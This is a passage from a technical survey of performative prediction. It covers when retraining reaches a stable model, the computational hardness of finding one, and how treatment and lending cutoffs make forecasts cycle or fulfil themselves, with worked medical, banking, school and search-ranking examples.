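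Barrow and Aubert were right that a vote share can't vary continuously, but how much this matters depends on how many people switch at once. In an electorate of 10,000 where no two voters switch at the same forecast, the result moves in steps of 0.01 percentage points, and some forecast comes within 0.01 points of the result. If 2,000 voters instead abandon a candidate as soon as the forecast reaches 50 percent, so that the candidate gets 60 percent of the vote when the forecast is below 50 and 40 percent otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 10 points.

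Economists also found that a correct forecast can fail to exist for less obvious reasons. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

### Searching for a stable model when ρ exceeds 1

When retraining fails, no other procedure is likely to find the stable model efficiently in general, even if ρ is only slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026) that the problem is PPAD-complete.

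PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. The standard illustration is a huge network of one-way streets, where each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. A route that has a start must also have an end, but the number of junctions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description, and nobody knows a general shortcut to the end. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

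The proof disguises other hard problems as retraining. Let T be any continuous map from the parameter set to itself whose fixed point is hard to find. Suppose that deploying θ puts all the data at the single point

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number, and the loss is ½‖z − θ‖². The best fit to a single point is the point itself, so θ is stable only if T(θ) = θ. Finding a stable model therefore means solving the original problem. Yet the data almost copy the model, so ρ is at most 1 + λL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of T. A small λ brings ρ as close to 1 as one likes, although the developer must then find the stable model more precisely.

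This trade-off between precision and ρ applies throughout the result. A model is stable to within α if, judging by the slope of the loss, no allowed change to its parameters would lower its loss on its own data by more than α. Finding such a model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most 1 + α/0.0147. At a tolerance of 0.00147, for example, the hard cases have a ρ of at most 1.1. These cases need only a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters.

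Efficient algorithms still exist for ρ slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give one for ρ up to about 1 + α⁴, and they cite a 2025 result by Jelena Diakonikolas that reaches about 1 + α, though its running time grows faster as the tolerance shrinks. At ρ = 1, a simple change to retraining called *Halpern iteration* is enough. It mixes each refit with the starting model, giving the starting model less weight every round. In the traffic example, where plain retraining alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, Halpern iteration gives 0.5, 0.433, 0.5, 0.46 and so on, approaching the correct forecast.

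The PPAD result would no longer be evidence that the problem is hard if someone found a fast algorithm for the whole class. The same paper also proves a lower bound that would hold even then. For some maps with ρ slightly above 1, the number of times a developer must deploy a model and refit grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Faster computers wouldn't reduce that number, because the developer lacks information about the map, and each deployment reveals it at only one point.

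Adding a larger penalty to the loss raises γ and so lowers ρ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can eliminate the meaningful stable models. Suppose a model forecasts θ, the outcome is y = 1 + 1.5θ, and the loss is (y − θ)². The only stable model is θ = −2, which forecasts its outcome perfectly, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75 and diverges. Adding θ² to the loss halves each refit. Retraining then converges to θ = 2, which is now the only stable model, but the outcome there is 4, twice the forecast.

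These hardness results all concern the worst-case map for a given ρ, and finding a stable model for a real population may be much easier. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find one in the usual form of strategic classification, but they suspect that the extra structure makes it easier. They show that the problem is PPAD-hard if the institution can also set the cost of changing one's features, for example through audits and penalties.

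### Prediction sets at sensitivity 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro find a similar threshold for *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. The developer measures how unusual each record in a fresh sample is under the model, then leaves out of the set any outcome that would be more unusual than, say, 90 percent of the sample. The set contains the true outcome about 90 percent of the time if future data come from the same distribution as the sample. They want this coverage to hold on the data that the stable model produces.

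If their sensitivity constant L is below 1, a developer can retrain until the model is close to stable and then build the sets. If the model is at distance d from the stable one, coverage falls by at most Ld. If L is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite sample can guarantee the coverage for every map unless it sometimes returns a set that contains every possible outcome.

Their proof compares two worlds in which the model's parameter θ is the forecast probability of a yes-or-no event. The event is slightly more likely than forecast in the first world, by an amount η, and slightly less likely in the second. After a forecast of 0.5, for example, the true probabilities might be 0.5001 and 0.4999. Retraining gradually moves the forecast to a stable value of 1 − η in the first world, where the event then almost always happens, and η in the second, where it almost never does. A useful prediction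 set must single out the right outcome, but if η is small enough relative to the sample size, the developer can't tell which world the data came from.

When L is below 1, the same amplification increases the amount of data needed for coverage. If the event's probability is a + Lθ, the stable forecast is a/(1 − L), so a small error in estimating a becomes 1/(1 − L) times as large. Because halving a statistical error takes about four times as much data, the sample must grow like 1/(1 − L)², which means 4 times as much data at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro checked this in simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, measuring the sample needed to bring the coverage shortfall under 2 percentage points. The required sample followed 107/(1 − L)² + 97 fairly closely, which is about 200 records without feedback and 1,290 at L = 0.7.

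Their threshold is on L, which is based on total variation, rather than on ρ. In the two-world proof, L and ρ are both 1 because the outcome is binary and squared loss makes β equal to γ. The distinction matters elsewhere because L, like ε, changes with the scale of θ. A value of 1 is therefore meaningful only on a scale like the one in the proof, where a unit of θ is a unit of probability.

### Results that inherit the assumption

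Later researchers kept the sensitivity condition and changed the training procedure or the setting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey covers many of these extensions.

Stochastic gradient descent updates the model after every record, or every few records, instead of refitting it completely. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved in 2020 that it converges under the same condition, ρ below 1, even if the developer deploys a new model after every record. The expected squared distance to the stable model then falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k updates. The analysis resembles the ordinary one, but feedback reduces the effective curvature from γ to γ − εβ, which reaches zero at ρ = 1. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also studied a developer who processes more and more records between deployments. This takes fewer deployments but more data, and it works better when feedback is strong.

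Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao explained why so many training methods still work when the data respond to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use their argument, which treats the developer as minimizing the loss on the stable model's data with slightly wrong gradients. By the duality step of the contraction proof, the gradient error is at most εβ times the distance to the stable model, so it shrinks to zero as the model approaches it. When ρ is below 1, the measured gradient is always less than 90 degrees from the correct one. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao extended this reasoning to accelerated and clipped gradient methods, among others.

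Work on richer settings adapts the condition to whatever responds to the model:

| Setting | What the sensitivity condition limits |
|---|---|
| Populations with memory (Brown and colleagues) | The response to both the deployed model and the previous distribution |
| Several learners who each see part of the data (Li and colleagues, 2022) | The average sensitivity across the learners' distributions |
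| Reinforcement learning (Mandal and colleagues, 2023) | Changes in the environment when the deployed policy changes |

Narang and colleagues (2023) study a multi-player version in which several institutions train models on populations that react to all of the models, as borrowers might react to competing banks. If the institutions retrain simultaneously, their models converge to a point where each is stable given the others, but again only under conditions on the losses and the populations' response. Bertrand and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for generative models trained partly on their own output, provided the share of generated data is small enough.

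Methods that look for the optimal model also use the assumption. Miller and colleagues show that if ρ is below 1/2 and the data distribution meets a further condition on how it varies between models, the performative risk has a single minimum, which a developer can find by repeatedly adjusting the model to lower the risk. Without these conditions, the developer has to explore, but Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) use the sensitivity constant to avoid deploying every candidate. Suppose the current model's performative risk is 0.30, and another model, at a distance of 0.1, has a loss of 0.40 on the current data. If ε is 0.5 and L_z is 1, deploying the other model could lower its loss by at most 0.05, to 0.35. That is still above 0.30, so the developer can reject the model without deploying it. If the data could change abruptly between the two models, this limit would not hold, and the developer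 would have to deploy the other model to learn how well it performs.

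## Retraining when the outcome jumps at a cutoff

In the simplest case with a cutoff, everyone is identical and gets the same prediction, so the model is a single number.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a model forecasts an outcome y with a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is (y − θ)². The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and always 1 if θ is smaller. If a developer deploys θ = 0, every outcome is 1, so the best fit is θ = 1. Deploying θ = 1 makes every outcome 0, so the next fit is θ = 0, and retraining alternates between the two forever. No other method could find a stable model either, because a stable forecast would have to equal the outcome it produces, and none does.

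The only condition of the existence theorem that fails is continuity, because every outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at the cutoff. The loss function is smooth and strongly convex, with β and γ both equal to 2, and the set of models is compact.

Both models in the cycle have a performative risk of 1, the highest possible, because each assigns probability 1 to an outcome that doesn't happen. The optimal model, θ = 1/2, has a performative risk of 1/4. Farina and Perdomo use a version in which a forecast of exactly 1/2 produces an outcome of 1 instead of 0. That version has no stable model either, but they show that a developer can reach a weaker kind of stability by randomizing among several models.

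### A treatment that works

Farina and Perdomo argue that the same thing can happen when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose each patient in a group has a 0.6 risk of a complication without treatment and a 0.3 risk with it, and doctors treat when the predicted risk is at least 0.5. The risks in this and the following examples are hypothetical.

Under squared loss, the best fit is the average outcome that the deployed model produced, a fact Hardt also uses to analyze retraining. The actual risk in one round therefore becomes the prediction in the next.

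| Round | Predicted risk | Doctors' decision | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Treat everyone | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Treat no one | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Treat everyone | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Treat no one | 0.6 |

Any forecast of 0.5 or more produces a risk of 0.3, and any lower forecast produces a risk of 0.6, so no forecast matches the risk it produces. Retraining alternates between 0.3 and 0.6 after the first round, whatever the starting forecast.

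In each round of 1,000 patients, 300 have complications if doctors treat them and 600 if they don't. The average is 450, but the doctors could have kept it at 300 by treating everyone in every round. They withhold treatment from the next group because they misread the new predicted risk of 0.3, which was correct for patients who received the treatment.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this mistake with influenza. Risk assessments in an unvaccinated population lead to widespread vaccination. The risk then appears much lower, and a naive update suggests that people no longer need the vaccine.

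One remedy Liley and colleagues discuss is a *hold-out set*, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score, so that the score can't influence their care. If the developer chooses these patients at random and fits each new model only to them, the model in the example predicts 0.6 every time, and doctors keep treating everyone else. This model isn't stable, because it predicts 0.6 for treated patients whose actual risk is 0.3. But it estimates the risk without treatment, which is what doctors need to know. Holding out 50 of every 1,000 patients would lead to about 15 additional complications among them per round, and they warn that the ethics need careful thought.

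Penalizing large predictions can also stop the cycle, but here it would harm patients. Hardt proves that adding δ times the squared prediction to the loss can make retraining converge when the average outcome is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the prediction. The theorem doesn't cover the patients' response, which jumps at the cutoff, but the penalty still divides each refitted prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.25, the prediction goes from 0.6 to 0.24 to 0.48 and stays there. Since 0.48 is below the cutoff, doctors never treat anyone again, and the actual risk stays at 0.6.

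Minimizing the performative risk barely protects the patients either. The optimal forecast is 0.5, which leads doctors to treat everyone and has a performative risk of 0.25. Lowering the forecast to 0.499 raises the performative risk only to 0.2502, but doctors then treat no one and twice as many patients have complications.

### The same jump without a cycle

Suppose instead that the risk is 0.9 without treatment and 0.6 with it. Treatment still lowers the risk by 0.3, and the cutoff for treatment is still 0.5. The first model predicts 0.9, doctors treat everyone, and the next model predicts 0.6. Because 0.6 is also above the cutoff, doctors treat everyone again, and this time the prediction is correct. Retraining reaches 0.6 within two rounds from any starting forecast.

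The jump is as large as before and the sensitivity assumption still fails, yet retraining converges.

These patients get the treatment in every round as long as the cutoff doesn't change. If a hospital raises its cutoff to 0.7 to save money, a prediction of 0.6 no longer leads to treatment. The risk returns to 0.9, and the predictions begin to alternate between 0.9 and 0.6, even though neither the patients nor the treatment has changed. Nobody could predict this from data collected under the stable model, because those data include only treated patients.

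A stable model can also leave everyone untreated. If the risk is 0.4 without treatment and 0.1 with it, retraining settles at 0.4, below the original cutoff of 0.5, even though treatment would prevent as many complications as in the other two examples. Withholding treatment may be the right decision if it is costly or has serious side effects, but the model's stability is not evidence for or against that decision.

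### A prediction that makes itself true

A bank might charge a steep interest rate when an applicant's predicted risk of default is at least 0.5. If applicants default with probability 0.7 at the steep rate and 0.3 at the ordinary rate, there are now two stable models. A prediction of 0.3 leads to the ordinary rate and a risk of 0.3, while a prediction of 0.7 leads to the steep rate and a risk of 0.7.

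The starting forecast determines which stable prediction retraining reaches. Two banks with identical applicants could start with forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55. After one round of retraining, the first bank predicts 0.3 and the second predicts 0.7, and neither changes its model again. At the first bank, 300 of every 1,000 borrowers default, compared with 700 at the second. The second bank's records match its prediction, so its borrowers appear to be bad risks even though the interest rate is causing most of the defaults.

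Both banks' models have a performative risk of 0.21, the lowest that any model achieves, so we can't choose between them by squared loss. To discover the better outcome, the second bank would have to offer the ordinary rate to some applicants it considers risky. In clinics too, whether a prediction model is self-fulfilling can depend on the sign of the treatment effect, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023).

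### When a stable model exists

In each of these examples, let r₀ be the probability of the outcome when the prediction is below the cutoff τ, and r₁ the probability when it is at or above τ. The jump is Δ = r₁ − r₀. The best fit is always r₀ or r₁, so only these two numbers can be stable models. The prediction r₀ is stable if it is below τ, and r₁ is stable if it is at or above τ.

| | r₁ is below τ | r₁ is at or above τ |
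|---|---|---|
| **r₀ is below τ** | One stable model, r₀ | Two stable models, r₀ and r₁ |
| **r₀ is at or above τ** | No stable model | One stable model, r₁ |

Stability therefore fails exactly when r₁ < τ ≤ r₀, meaning that the jump is self-negating and the cutoff lies between the two probabilities. In the medical case, treatment lowers the risk from at or above the cutoff to below it, which doctors would normally call a success.

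The rule also covers schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is *below* a cutoff. Here r₀ is the graduation rate with help and r₁ is the rate without it. If help raises the rate from 0.4 to 0.7 and the cutoff is 0.5, a prediction of 0.4 leads the school to help everyone, and 70 percent graduate. The next model predicts 0.7, so the school withdraws the help and the rate falls to 0.4. The cycle then repeats, and every other class goes without help that would have raised its graduation rate.

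### How close a forecast can come

Some forecasts are closer to stable than others, even when none is exactly stable. For this group of identical people, the stability gap α under squared loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the probability it produces. If no stable model exists, the smallest possible difference, before squaring, is the distance from the cutoff to the nearer of r₀ and r₁.

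In the example where the risk is 0.6 without treatment and 0.3 with it, a forecast just under the 0.5 cutoff leaves patients untreated, so it is about 0.1 too low and the gap is about 0.01. A forecast of 0.5 leads doctors to treat, so it is 0.2 too high and the gap is 0.04. A developer who wanted the model closest to stable would choose the lower forecast, and doctors would treat no one.

A small jump at the cutoff can rule out exact stability without causing a large error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome's probability is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. No forecast is correct, but each is wrong by only 0.01, a stability gap of 0.0001, which few developers would notice.

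Retraining still greatly increases the performative risk in this example. Starting from a forecast of 0, it raises the forecast by 0.01 each round until the forecast reaches 0.5, then alternates between 0.51 and 0.5. When the forecast is 0, the event almost never happens, so the performative risk is 0.01, the lowest possible. After 50 rounds, the event happens about half the time and the performative risk is about 0.25, close to the maximum. Most of this increase comes from the gradual part of the response, since the forecast doesn't reach the cutoff until the end.

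### Cycles without a jump

As in the traffic example, predictions can alternate even though a stable model exists. Liley and colleagues study risk scores in a setting where higher scores lead to larger interventions and the response has no jumps. Each patient then has exactly one score that matches their risk after the intervention it leads to. But if the response is steep enough at that score, retraining won't reach it from any other starting point, and the scores approach a pattern of alternating between two values. In their calculated example, retraining converges for some combinations of patient features but not others.

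Retraining can fail to settle even under a gradual treatment rule if the rule is too steep. Suppose the patients have a risk of 0.6 untreated and 0.3 treated, and doctors replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual rule. They treat no one at a predicted risk of 0.4, everyone at 0.6, and a steadily increasing share in between. A prediction of 0.48 is now stable, because doctors treat 40 percent of patients and the average risk is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48. But each change in the prediction between 0.4 and 0.6 moves the actual risk 1.5 times as far in the opposite direction. A developer who starts at 0.47 and keeps retraining gets 0.495, then 0.4575, and eventually the old cycle between 0.6 and 0.3.

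If the share of patients treated rises more slowly, from 0% at a predicted risk of 0.2 to 100% at 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.5. Retraining from 0.6 then gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.475, and converges to about 0.467. In general, the ratio is the treatment effect divided by the width of the range over which doctors change their decisions. In this example, retraining therefore converges to the stable model only if the range is wider than 0.3, and a more effective treatment would require a wider range.

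Liley and colleagues argue that convergence wouldn't necessarily be good for patients either. A hospital can't give everyone the largest intervention, so it needs a score it can use to direct resources to where they prevent the most harm. A score that correctly predicts the risk after treatment generally doesn't do this. In the gradual example, the stable model leaves more than half of the patients untreated, each with a risk of 0.6.

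### Why upward jumps do not remove stability

A stable model always exists when predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning that a higher forecast never lowers the probability of the outcome. At least one forecast then equals the probability it produces, no matter how many jumps the response has. This is a simple case of a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1955.

A graph of the outcome's probability against the forecast shows why. The graph is on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0 and on or below it at a forecast of 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. To get from one side to the other without touching the diagonal, the graph must jump downwards across it. A rising response has only upward jumps, so its graph must touch the diagonal somewhere.

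The continuity that economists assumed in 1954 is therefore necessary only for some kinds of feedback. If voters switch to the expected winner, a correct public forecast exists even when thousands switch at the same moment.

Tarski's theorem also applies to many predictions at once. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) uses it for games in which players commit in advance to how they will react to one another. For a bank with several groups of applicants, the theorem guarantees a stable set of predictions if raising the predicted default risk for one group never lowers the actual default risk of any group. A school with a fixed budget might not meet the corresponding condition, because predicting a higher graduation rate for one group could shift help from that group to another, lowering the first group's rate and raising the second's.

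When a rising response has several stable models, one of them has the lowest prediction for every group. If a bank starts retraining with predictions of zero, each refit produces predictions at least as high as the last, but never higher than those of the lowest stable model. In the example with default risks of 0.3 and 0.7, the bank would settle at 0.3 and never charge the steep rate.

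## When a cutoff makes the whole distribution jump

In the examples of the previous section, everyone in a group had the same prediction, so everyone crossed the cutoff at once. Real patients and students have different predictions, and a small change in the model takes only some of them across. The difference matters for the main argument against the sensitivity assumption, which Farina and Perdomo made in February 2026 in their paper on online algorithms and repeated in September in the one on minimal deployments. The argument has four steps:

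1. Decision-makers such as doctors and schools act on cutoffs.
2. Crossing the cutoff therefore changes a person's outcome probability abruptly, by the jump Δ.
3. The distribution map D(θ) is therefore discontinuous.
4. The classical guarantees assume a Lipschitz map, so they do not apply.

A jump in each person's outcome does not necessarily make D(θ) jump, because D(θ) describes a whole population, which can respond smoothly even if each member responds with a jump. As with voters and election forecasts, the effect depends on how many people switch at once. In the September paper, Farina and Perdomo write that D(θ) is discontinuous "whenever" people choose actions by thresholding a prediction, which is too strong. Valdrighi and colleagues correctly write only that thresholding "can break" the sensitivity assumption.

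### How many people cross at once

In outcome performativity, the features stay fixed. Perdomo lets the outcome's probability be any function of a person's features and prediction, so that probability can jump for an individual.

Now compare the data under two models, θ and θ'. Both distributions contain the same people with the same features. Anyone who gets the same treatment under both models also has the same outcome probability under both. Only people whose treatment flips contribute to the difference. For each of them, at most Δ of probability has to move between outcome 0 and outcome 1, which are a distance of 1 apart. Averaging over the population gives

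W₁(D(θ), D(θ')) ≤ Δ × (share of people whose treatment flips),

where Δ is the largest jump that anyone has. If all the flips go in the same direction and everyone has the same jump, the two sides are equal. The overall outcome rate then changes by exactly the amount on the right, and the Wasserstein-1 distance can't be smaller than the change in that rate.

The number of flips depends on two more quantities. Let K be the most that anyone's score can move when θ changes by one unit. Let m be a cap on the density of scores near the cutoff, so that a narrow band of width w contains at most a share mw of the population. If the parameters change by a small distance d, a person can cross only if their score was within Kd of the cutoff. Such people lie in a band of width 2Kd, so at most a share 2mKd of the population flips. Therefore

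ε ≤ 2ΔmK.

For models that are far apart, we can go from one to the other in small steps and add up the distances, if the cap on the density holds for every model along the way. If a change in the model moves all scores in the same direction, only people on one side of the cutoff can cross it, and the bound falls to ΔmK.

Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk of complications by 0.3, and each percentage point of predicted risk near the cutoff contains 2 percent of patients, so m = 2. Raising every prediction by 0.01 brings another 2 percent of patients into treatment and lowers the overall complication rate by 0.006. Raising every prediction by 0.001 lowers it by 0.0006. In both cases the complication rate falls by 0.6 times the change in predictions, and the same holds for any smaller change. D(θ) is therefore Lipschitz, even though each newly treated patient's risk drops by 0.3 all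 at once.

Variation among the decision-makers has the same effect as variation among the patients, because only the distance between a person's score and the cutoff applied to them matters. If every doctor uses a sharp cutoff but the cutoffs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the share of patients treated rises gradually with the prediction, even if all the patients are identical.

### From a varied population to a uniform one

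In the previous section, doctors treated patients whose predicted risk was 0.5 or more, and every patient's risk was 0.6 without treatment and 0.3 with it. We can make the patients' risks differ and then gradually shrink the differences. Each patient has one feature, x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The risk without treatment is 0.6 + b(x − 1/2), and treatment subtracts 0.3. Here b is the difference in untreated risk between the highest-risk and lowest-risk patients, so b = 0 gives the original group. The model predicts θ + bx, where b is known and retraining adjusts only θ.

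The predictions are spread evenly over a range of width b, so their density is 1/b. While the cutoff lies inside that range, raising θ by a small amount δ brings another δ/b of the patients into treatment. All of them flip in the same direction and have the same jump, so the distance between the two distributions is exactly 0.3δ/b, and

ε = 0.3/b.

Retraining is easiest to follow through the average prediction, M = θ + b/2. Doctors treat a share 1/2 + (M − 0.5)/b of patients, or nobody if that formula is negative and everybody if it exceeds 1. Retraining with squared loss makes the next average prediction equal the average outcome, which is 0.6 minus 0.3 times the share treated.

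| b | Untreated risks | ε | Average prediction in successive rounds | Stable average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.39, 0.516, 0.440, 0.486, … | 0.469 |
| 0.05 | 0.575 to 0.625 | 6 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, … | 0.493 |
| 0 | 0.6 for everyone | infinite | 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, … | none |

At b = 0.5, retraining converges to a model under which doctors treat 44 percent of patients. At b = 0.05, there is a stable model under which doctors treat 36 percent, but retraining doesn't converge to it. Each round moves the prediction to the other side of the stable value and 6 times as far from it. A developer who starts at 0.493, less than 0.0002 from the exact value, gets 0.492, 0.498, 0.462 and 0.6, and then the predictions alternate between 0.3 and 0.6. This developer couldn't tell from the retraining records alone whether b is 0.05 or everyone in the population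 is identical.

The map is Lipschitz for every b above 0, but the classical theorem of Perdomo and colleagues also requires ρ to be below 1. Here β is slightly larger than γ, because the loss depends on x as well as on the outcome, so the condition holds only for b above about 0.314. (Retraining converges for any b above 0.3.) When b is positive but too small to meet this condition, the four-step argument reaches a true conclusion through a false step. The guarantees don't apply because the feedback is too strong, not because D(θ) is discontinuous. Farina and Perdomo mention strong continuous feedback as a separate gap in the classical analysis. In populations that respond to cutoffs, it may well be more common than discontinuity.

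This simple kind of retraining requires Δ × m to be below 1. A treatment that lowers risk by 0.3 meets this condition if each percentage point of predicted risk around the cutoff contains fewer than about 3.3 percent of patients. For a treatment that lowers risk by 0.05, the limit is 20 percent. So a weak intervention is unlikely to make retraining cycle unless the predictions are tightly bunched.

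### Retraining can bunch the predictions

The example keeps the slope b fixed, which helps retraining more than it might seem. At b = 0.5, the stable model underpredicts by about 0.13 for every untreated patient and overpredicts by about 0.17 for every treated one. These errors cancel on average, and the model can't correct them separately because it has only one adjustable number.

Retraining on this population converged with the slope fixed, but a developer would normally refit the slope as well, and then retraining cycles. Starting with data from untreated patients, the best fit has an average prediction of 0.6 and a slope of 0.5, so doctors treat the 70 percent of patients with x of at least 0.3. Treatment makes these patients, who are at highest risk, look much safer in the records. The next fit therefore has an average of 0.39 and a slope of only 0.122, and its highest prediction, about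 0.45, is below the cutoff. Doctors treat nobody, so the next data again come from untreated patients and the cycle starts over.

The density m therefore depends on the treatment as well as the population. Giving an effective treatment to the people at highest risk flattens the observed relation between features and outcomes, so the refitted model gives people more similar scores. A stable model exists here too, with a slope of about 0.08, but its predictions are six times as dense as those of the first model.

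A fully flexible model, which fits a separate prediction for each value of x, would lose all the benefit of averaging. Patients with the same x would form a uniform group like those in the previous section. At b = 0.5, the 60 percent of patients with x between 0.3 and 0.9 would have no stable prediction, because treatment moves their risk across the cutoff.

### When the jump is real

D(θ) jumps if a noticeable share of people have exactly the same score, because they all cross the cutoff together. In that case, no finite m bounds the density, and no finite ε satisfies the sensitivity assumption.

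Shared scores are common when the model distinguishes only a few kinds of people. If one final group of a decision tree contains 5 percent of a district's students and the group's score crosses the cutoff, those students all gain or lose help together. Tree ensembles produce many more distinct scores, but people with identical records still get identical scores.

Rounding can have the same effect if it is applied to a model's inputs rather than to its displayed scores. Suppose a model uses only whether a patient is over 65 and whether the patient has diabetes. It can produce at most four scores, so a small change in a weight can move a quarter of the patients across the cutoff. If a computer instead calculates risks to many decimal places and displays them to the nearest percent, doctors who treat at a displayed 50 percent are treating everyone with a calculated risk of at least 49.5 percent.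 The cutoff has moved slightly, but patients still cross it one at a time.

Nearly constant models are a less obvious case. If a linear model's slope can be any number, it can be 0, which gives everyone the same prediction. Allowing this one model makes ε infinite, even if the developer never deploys anything like it. The developer could exclude such models by requiring a slope of at least, say, 0.1, which would cap the density in the example at 10.

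A jump makes ε infinite whether it does a lot of harm or a little. In the example with b = 0.5 and a fixed slope, suppose we replace the evenly spread patients with 20 equally large groups whose members all have the same x. Each group that crosses the cutoff now changes the overall complication rate by 0.015 in one step, so the sensitivity assumption fails. Starting from an average prediction of 0.6, doctors treat 14 groups, then 6, 10, 8 and 9, and from then on they always treat the same 9, so retraining has found an exactly stable model. If the cutoff is 0.51 instead of 0.5, retraining never finds a stable model and ends up alternating between 8 and 9 groups, with average predictions of 0.48 and 0.465. Few hospitals would notice the difference between these two outcomes. Both are much closer to the smooth case than to the uniform group, where doctors treat everyone in one round and nobody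 in the next, although ε is infinite in all three cases with jumps.

### Rankings and limited places

Many institutions have no fixed threshold. A school may have 100 places in a tutoring program and give them to the students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. The hundredth-lowest score is then the cutoff, and it moves when the model changes.

The flip-share bound still holds when one student's place depends on other students' scores, because it depends only on the share of students whose treatment changes, not on why it changes. But a student's score and the cutoff can now move towards each other. If no score moves by more than Kd, the cutoff also moves by at most Kd, so a student as far as 2Kd from the cutoff may cross it, and the bound on ε doubles to 4ΔmK.

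In other ways, limited places weaken the feedback. If a new model raises everyone's predicted risk by the same amount, their ranking stays the same and nobody's treatment changes. Suppose the hospital in the example can treat only 40 percent of patients and always chooses those with the highest predictions. The average outcome is then 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 for every θ, and retraining settles in a single round. Even at b = 0, where a fixed cutoff left no stable model, an average prediction of 0.48 is correct if the hospital breaks ties by lottery.

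Cycles can still arise if retraining changes how patients are ranked by risk. Suppose two equally large groups have untreated risks of 0.6 and 0.5, treatment lowers risk by 0.3, and the hospital can treat only half of its patients. It treats the first group, whose risk falls to 0.3. The refitted model now ranks the second group higher, at 0.5, so the hospital treats that group instead, and its risk falls to 0.2 while the first group's returns to 0.6. The hospital then returns to treating the first group, and the cycle repeats. The overall complication rate is 40 percent in every round, so a developer who watched only that rate would not notice the cycle.

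Search engines also rank by prediction, and Farina and Perdomo cite online search as one of their examples of jumps. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much a result's position affects its clicks. For five months, 85 participants used a browser extension that rearranged their everyday search results. For each query, it randomly left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the top two results. The researchers recruited participants personally, so they weren't a random sample of the public, but the random assignment makes the comparison between arrangements fair. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

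Swapping the top two results cut the click rate of the usual top result from 43 to 24 percent. Moving that result to third place lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points. The usual second result lost 39 percent of its clicks when it dropped to third.

A tiny difference in predicted relevance can decide which result comes first, so this is good evidence of a jump for a single result, but much weaker evidence of one in the whole distribution of clicks. The extension swapped results regardless of how close they were in relevance, whereas a small update to a ranking model would reverse only near ties. If an update reversed the top two results in 1 percent of queries, and position affected clicks as much in those queries as in others, the average click rate of the results that used to be first would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points across all queries.

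Position may matter more or less than usual in near ties. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) provide evidence from search ads, using a *regression discontinuity*, a method that compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on their estimate that showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second adds 0.0048 clicks per view. This is 21 percent of the second slot's usual click rate, but less than half a percentage point, because people seldom click on ads. The bound on ε uses the absolute effect rather than the relative one.

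Even a true jump in D(θ) wouldn't rule out a stable ranking here, because rankings are self-fulfilling. In every arrangement that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested, the result in first place got the most clicks on average, and they conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. A search engine that learned only from clicks might therefore keep whichever order it started with. Relevance still affected clicks, since the usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the others did there.

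### People who move to the cutoff

The features have stayed fixed so far, but loan applicants who care only about being accepted either change theirs just enough to reach the cutoff or don't change them at all.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, examined what such behavior does to the data. In the standard model, everyone knows the decision rule, values acceptance equally, and faces a cost that grows with the distance moved. People just below the cutoff move up to it, which leaves a spike of applicants at the cutoff and an empty stretch below it. They prove that if these responses change the distribution at all, the new distribution can't be continuous. Letting costs differ from person to person doesn't solve the problem, because cost affects whether people move but not where. If people respond only approximately,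 the spike spreads out, but still nobody stops just short of the cutoff.

They argue that real data often look different. Lenders commonly used a FICO credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, but the distribution of scores in a 2003 data set appears continuous and covers the whole range from 300 to 850. The review site Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants just below a rounding threshold a reason to post fake reviews. Yet in 2012 Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder found no significant break in the density of restaurants at these thresholds. New York exam scores did bunch just above the cutoffs, but only while teachers could adjust the grades.

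This evidence counts against perfect responses. It is weaker evidence that people respond smoothly, because a population that doesn't respond at all would also produce a smooth curve. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders use information besides the credit score and don't all use the same cutoff.

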